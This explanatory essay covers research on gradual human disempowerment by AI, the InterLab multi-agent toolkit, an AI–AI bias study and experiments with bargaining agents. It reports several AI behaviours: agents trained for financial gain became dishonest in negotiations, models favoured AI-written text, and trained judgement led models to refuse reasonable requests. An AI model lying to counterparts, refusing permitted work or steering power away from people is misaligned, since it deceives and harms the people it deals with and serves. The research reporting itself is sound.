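Cost shares describe one project or field at a time, but ACS also worries about what happens when AI takes over work in many fields at once. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, which Gavenčiak signed, the group proposed studying ecosystems of AI services, an idea it took partly from the researcher Eric Drexler. The systems in such an ecosystem differ in power, specialisation and how much they act like agents, and none is powerful enough to take over.

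ACS thought this would change what protecting people involves, since danger could come from the ecosystem without any single system seeking power. The group wanted to know whether competition pushes AI systems towards certain common forms. It also worried about "molochs", patterns that emerge from many interactions, acquire a kind of agency and begin to pursue their own goals. In a mild hypothetical case, purchasing AIs might come to favour suppliers whose sales AIs reply fastest. Firms with human sales staff would then lose business, although nobody had decided to get rid of salespeople.

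Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave this kind of worry its fullest form. The six authors are Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Gavenčiak is not one of them, and nothing in his comments shows whether he agrees with the whole argument. It has six core claims:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
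2. People keep these systems on track deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system make others worse, as when companies use their money to influence policy.
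6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet even their basic needs.

The argument depends heavily on the second claim. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also relies on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If it could live off taxes on AI companies and use AI to keep order, it would depend on its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

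Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI and share out the money would not solve the problem, because people who lived on such payments would lose their economic leverage over the state while it gained leverage over them. They also expect competition to discourage restraint, because companies and countries that keep humans closely involved may lose to those that don't.

People could become disempowered without becoming poor, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. They compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In the "absolute" form, AI outbids people for land and energy, and some people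 can no longer afford necessities.

Their proposals for measuring the shift resemble Gavenčiak's. They want statisticians to record AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Counting decisions avoids the problem with falling token prices, because a decision made by AI counts as one decision however little it costs. They say bluntly that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for prevention.

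### Whether an aligned AGI would be enough

Some people would align the first AGI with its developers and leave politics to it. Their response to this worry is that if the AGI is truly capable and does what the developers want, the developers can ask it how to avoid gradual disempowerment, and it will probably give better answers than researchers can now.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, supports part of this view. The critic argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Such an AI might even give people more effective control over their situation. The critic also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

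The critic mainly objects to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate risk. In the versions the critic finds most convincing, either the AI is misaligned or power ends up with a few people, and other researchers already study both dangers. The critic does find one version distinct and worth some thought, in which AI systems are partly misaligned but don't seek power. The critic guesses that scenarios outside the familiar categories are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

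The objection has some force. A state with AI police and AI tax revenue still has someone in charge, at least at first, and its citizens may care little whether people call the result disempowerment or dictatorship. But the person in charge may face rivals who delegate more and move faster. If leaders who insist on making their own decisions keep losing, power can pass from the few people in charge to their AI systems, even if those systems never disobey an order.

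Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that is aligned with them. The essay *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help at the margin but points out that states and corporations pursue goals too. It supposes that humans have 60% of the agency in the world, and corporations and states have 20% each. If AI doubled what individuals could do and quadrupled what corporations and states could do, the human share would fall to about 43%, even though everyone had a loyal assistant and was more capable than before. The multipliers are invented, and the human share would rise if AI helped individuals more than it helped corporations and states.

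Both sides can accept that each AI does what its user asks, but they disagree about whether better AI for everyone would make problems between users easier or harder to solve. For example, two small countries in an arms race might each have an excellent and loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a treaty that human negotiators had missed and work out how to verify it. But the same technology could make weapons easier to hide and leave less time to negotiate. Nobody has yet been able to observe which effect is stronger at that level of capability.

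A good adviser would presumably warn people that they were losing influence, but the warning would help only if they could still act on it. The critic's confidence in responding to problems as they come up is reasonable if people can reverse the early stages, but much less so if they first lose the influence they would need to respond.

The answer also depends on how evenly power is spread. If one developer's AGI became far stronger than everything else, it could end the competition that drives gradual disempowerment, but everyone else would then depend on what that developer wanted, which is concentration of power again. If no system pulls ahead, as Kulveit's argument about continuity suggests, the competition continues and the developer's AGI is one strong system among many. In both cases, alignment with the developer would remove a very large danger but would not guarantee a good outcome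 for everyone else.

### The post-AGI workshops

Several talks at a 2025 workshop on what might follow AGI dealt with competition. Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone with good values could compete with "locusts", which want to use all available resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Morgan MacInnes argued that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell answered him with a model in which states can settle into a stable pattern that maintains their citizens' welfare if there are only two of them.

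Patell's model was one of the more hopeful results, but it covers a very simple world. In the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), one of the organisers wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. The organiser did not think this meant humanity was doomed, but described the best available plan as basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold", and worried that the event might make it look as if experts had the situation under control. The organisers scheduled another workshop, on culture, economics and governance after AGI, for 3 December 2025 in San Diego.

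Gavenčiak did not give a talk at the first workshop, and his comments on the Alignment Forum don't describe the world after AGI in detail. The closest he comes is his earlier remark about a future that people would find repugnant today but reach by steps they endorse.

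## Experiments with interacting language models

Gavenčiak (2024) argued in *InterLab* that researchers can already study some of these questions by letting language models interact and watching what happens. The post, published on 22 January 2024, introduced a software toolkit of the same name.

His questions included how institutions would work if they ran on AI thinking, and what happens when AI systems deal with each other where people used to. He accepted that many such questions need better theory first, but he believed that experiments could correct theorists' intuitions and that alignment theory would improve if it developed in closer contact with data. He also hoped for practical benefits, such as negotiation aids and tests of how models behave in groups. He conceded that many mainstream researchers were already experimenting with language models, but he expected alignment researchers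 to want different hypotheses tested.

He also thought a system is sometimes easier to predict as a whole than by modelling its members. Planners can forecast the flow of passengers through a city's transit network without knowing why each passenger is travelling. People have designed some institutions, such as markets and courts, so that the outcome doesn't depend too much on any individual.

The transit example works partly because passengers differ, so their quirks tend to cancel out. Thousands of copies of one language model share the same quirks, which may add up instead. Someone could still predict how the copies behave as a group, but only after measuring those shared quirks. This is a reason to do the experiments, though it makes the comparison with passengers less reassuring.

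Gavenčiak warned of the risk of "over-updating" on current AI systems, and his own post contains an example. He wrote that language models did not seem good at handling game-theoretic situations strategically, but two years later *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a model that outperformed human traders in a bargaining game.

### One car sale, step by step

Gavenčiak wrote InterLab, a free Python package, with Ada Böhm, a colleague at the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS). The starting point recommended in its README is a negotiation over a car.

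The toolkit's design follows a standard model called a *partially observable Markov decision process*. An actor sees part of the situation's current state and picks an action, and the action, sometimes together with chance, produces the next state. In a car sale, the full state includes what each side privately wants. The buyer sees the seller's offers but not the lowest price the seller would take. By contrast, both players in the pursuit games of Gavenčiak's theses could see the whole graph. With two actors who want different things, the model becomes a game in the mathematical sense.

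In InterLab, a run of such a sale goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher creates two actors, a buyer and a seller, and tells each what its user wants. Both are normally language models, but a person can play either part through a web page.
2. The *environment*, the part of the program that keeps track of the negotiation and applies its rules, gives the buyer an observation, such as the seller's latest message.
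3. The buyer's memory stores the observation. In a long negotiation, one kind of memory condenses older entries so that everything still fits into the text the model can read at once. Another kind looks up the past entries closest in meaning to the current situation.
4. The program asks the buyer for its move. The researcher can demand a *typed* answer, in which each field must hold a particular kind of data. For a car sale, the fields might be a message in words, a price as a number, and a yes or no to the last offer. InterLab gives the model a description of the format (a *schema*) and an example, checks the reply, and asks again if the reply doesn't fit.
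5. The environment applies the move and gives the seller its next observation, and the two go on taking turns.

InterLab logs all of this in nested layers, so a researcher can look at the whole negotiation, open one turn, and then open a single request to the model within that turn. This matters because the experiments produce a lot of text, and a model that misreads an early offer can spoil the rest of the negotiation.

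The researcher can also copy the state of the environment partway through a run and try a different continuation. If a sale collapsed after the buyer's third offer, the researcher could go back to just before that offer, replace it with a politer message and rerun the rest. Language models answer partly at random, so a fair comparison requires many runs of each version. Gavenčiak wanted to build more on this feature, including an actor that searches possible continuations for the best reply, and he connected this actor with research on manipulation. He also planned scenarios in which some agents watch others negotiate and try to detect manipulation.

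Asking a model to answer in a fixed data format may change what it decides. In a 2023 README, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) raised this as a research question. The group suggested having the model answer first in ordinary prose, then using a second, independent request to extract the data from that prose. ACS's best-known experiment uses this method.

### Three proposals, and what became of the toolkit

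Gavenčiak described three experiments that he thought people could start immediately. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an AI assistant negotiate for them. He wanted to know whether the assistants could find *Pareto improvements*, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, over what people achieve in limited time. He also asked whether smarter models negotiate better, whether telling a model to be aggressive helps, and whether alignment training, such as training on people's ratings of a model's answers, makes a model a better or worse negotiator. Finally, he asked whether one can tell a fair negotiation from a manipulative one.

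Gavenčiak's second proposal was to have AI agents debate before answering when it is unclear whether a model should refuse a request, much as people think through a difficult moral question. Developers mostly try to train good judgement directly into the model, which he compared to teaching a person infallible moral intuition. He thought that this usually produces models that refuse reasonable requests. Many current models do something similar to his proposal by reasoning in writing before they reply, although each model reasons alone instead of debating with others.

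In the third, a group of language models would take the different positions in a disagreement and look for its cruxes, the unclear points, and the strong and weak evidence. He hoped the resulting map would help people understand the disagreement or focus a meeting on what mattered.

Gavenčiak doesn't seem to have published results from any of the three. He had written that the list was more than the group could take on and that he hoped others would join in. Other researchers have since used their own software to answer several of the negotiation questions.

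InterLab has been idle for some time. Its last release, version 0.4.1, is more than two years old, according to *Recent Releases of interlab* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The index's main entry for the project, *InterLab*, lists 20 stars (users' bookmarks), three copies made by other developers, 16 open issues and no other package that depends on it. People can use a toolkit without appearing in these figures, but there is little sign of the shared base for collaboration that Gavenčiak wanted. InterLab relies on an early version of LangChain, a library for connecting programs to language models, so anyone who wanted to use it with current models would probably have to update it first.

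### A preference for AI-written text

The one clear published use of InterLab is in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a study in *PNAS* of whether language models favour text written by other language models. Gavenčiak is the fourth of its six authors, who also include Böhm and Kulveit. An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), lists Laurito, Davis, Peli Grietzer and Kulveit as equal contributors, but not Gavenčiak or Böhm. Gavenčiak is one of three people credited with the study's code, which suggests that his part was at least partly technical.

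Laurito and colleagues took the idea for their experiment from studies of discrimination in hiring. In one Swedish study, employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. In the language-model version, the two texts describe the same item, and their prose style may signal the writer's identity.

The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a plain list of facts, and a model then wrote a new description from the title and that list. For each paper, a model wrote an abstract from the full text and was asked to keep it about as long as the original. For each film, a model wrote a plot summary from only the title and year. A language model then read the human and the AI text and recommended a product to buy, a paper to include in a literature review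 or a film to purchase. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. The choosing model answered in free prose, and InterLab extracted its choice with a separate request.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote texts and chose between items. For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same kind of choice without knowing which text a model had written. The AI-written texts they saw were all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the AI-written text.

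| Item | Writer | Humans | Language models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues define the bias as the difference between the last two rates, so a preference that people share doesn't count. By that measure the bias is very large for products, moderate for papers and small or absent for films.

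They describe two ways it could do harm. If companies use AI assistants to sift through offers and applications, people who can't or won't use AI to write theirs will lose out, and everyone else will in effect have to pay for AI help to be considered. More speculatively, AI agents that trade on their own account might come to deal mostly with each other, which would be a concrete mechanism for gradual disempowerment.

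### Whether the AI text was simply better

An alternative explanation is that the models write better descriptions and the choosers notice. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered a critical letter in *PNAS* with *Reply to Yu et al*, which Gavenčiak co-signed. They pointed out that professionals often write product descriptions and that scientists put real effort into their abstracts. They also argued that if AI text is merely more effective at persuading AI, that is the risk they set out to study.

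The reply is convincing for products, where people clearly preferred the human text and models clearly preferred the AI text. It is weaker for papers, because people also liked GPT-4's abstracts, and in 2024 the team called the evidence of bias in that experiment inconclusive. The film summaries are the hardest to interpret, because a model writing from memory may include events that differ from those in the Wikipedia summary, so a chooser could prefer the film for its plot instead of the prose.

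The human figures are also rough. Thirteen assistants can't represent shoppers or academics in general, and Kulveit and colleagues agreed that larger and more varied groups should repeat the test. The assistants could also say they had no preference. In the 2024 version, those answers stay in the total, which lowers the measured human preference for AI text. Leaving them out raises the figure for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to about 65%.

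A second problem is that some models tend to pick whatever comes first. When comparing products, Llama chose the first option 73% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring either side, but the bias can still hide a real preference. Suppose a model picks the first text automatically in 80% of cases and chooses on content in the other 20%, where it takes the AI text nine times out of ten. Overall, it will choose the AI text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which looks close to indifference. Order effects therefore make the published rates more likely to understate the preference than to overstate it.

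Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reproduced every published rate from the study's public data, which contains 21,828 valid choices. In the typical run for which he had data, the models' choices depended only on the order of the options for about 40% of the items. The main finding still held, as all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time.

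Żatuchin then tested whether each model prefers its own writing. Each of the five models judged text written by all five, which gave 25 rates for each kind of item, including five for models judging their own text. Pooled across the three kinds of item, the rates for a model's own text were only 1.9 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Of the 120 possible ways to label the choosers, 17 gave a difference at least as large. The test would very probably have detected a difference of five points. The 2024 version's subtitle states that language models "Favor Their Own Generated Content", while the *PNAS* subtitle refers more broadly to communications that language models generate. Żatuchin's result supports the later wording. He runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question bears on his business.

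The transit comparison doesn't account for this shared preference. If every model leans the same way, the preference won't average out in a market with many different AI buyers.

Żatuchin reanalysed old data, though, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier, so neither study gives rates for the models people use now. In the nearest later test, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models compare CVs. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred CVs they had written to those written by humans or other models, even when the content was equally good, and this self-preference ranged from 68% to 88% across major models.

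Human writers lose in both results, but the winners differ. If models share a taste, a job applicant can use any good model's help, but if each model prefers its own writing, the applicant does best by guessing which model the employer uses. The tasks and models differ, so both results may be correct.

### AI agents that bargain for people

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment similar to the Alice and Bob one, but with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting the employees. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

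Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. Gavenčiak wanted to use saved states for this kind of comparison, with everything else held as equal as possible. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

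Gavenčiak had asked whether smarter models would do better, and they did. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Aggressive instructions made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

The results were less reassuring on his question about recognising fairness. People with the weaker agent, Haiku, got worse prices and mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and the market was friendly, so a market of strangers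 might well be harsher.

Project Deal can't show whether the agents found Pareto improvements over human bargaining, because nobody traded the same goods without AI. Better prices for one side wouldn't show it either, since they are worse prices for the other. *Choose Your Agent* comes closer to testing this. Zhu and colleagues had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and could gain by swapping them. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third the player could delegate the turn to the AI.

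Only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gain. Players who weren't using the AI also benefited, because the delegates made offers that were good for both sides. But 44% of participants liked the adviser best, and only 19% the delegate. The AI's proposals were better than the human ones in every version of the game, but people often edited or ignored them when they could, and lost much of the benefit. Gavenčiak had described this danger in his comment on cyborg periods.

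A higher total doesn't prove that every player came out ahead, so this is only a partial yes to his question about Pareto improvements. The game also assigns each chip a value in money, which leaves out other things people care about. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Similar totals could hide these differences in behavior, as well as differences in how well each participant does, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand such systems only as a whole.

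Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, built a bargaining simulation much like InterLab's car sale. Each agent writes a short private note on its strategy and then fills in a typed form with a message, an action and a price. Agents trained for financial gain got better deals but also became more dishonest. Gavenčiak had asked the reverse question, whether training a model to behave well makes it a better or worse negotiator, and none of these four studies tests that. But the result suggests that a company selling negotiation agents would face a trade-off between better deals and honesty, since its customers can see the price they got more easily than the lies their agent told to get it.
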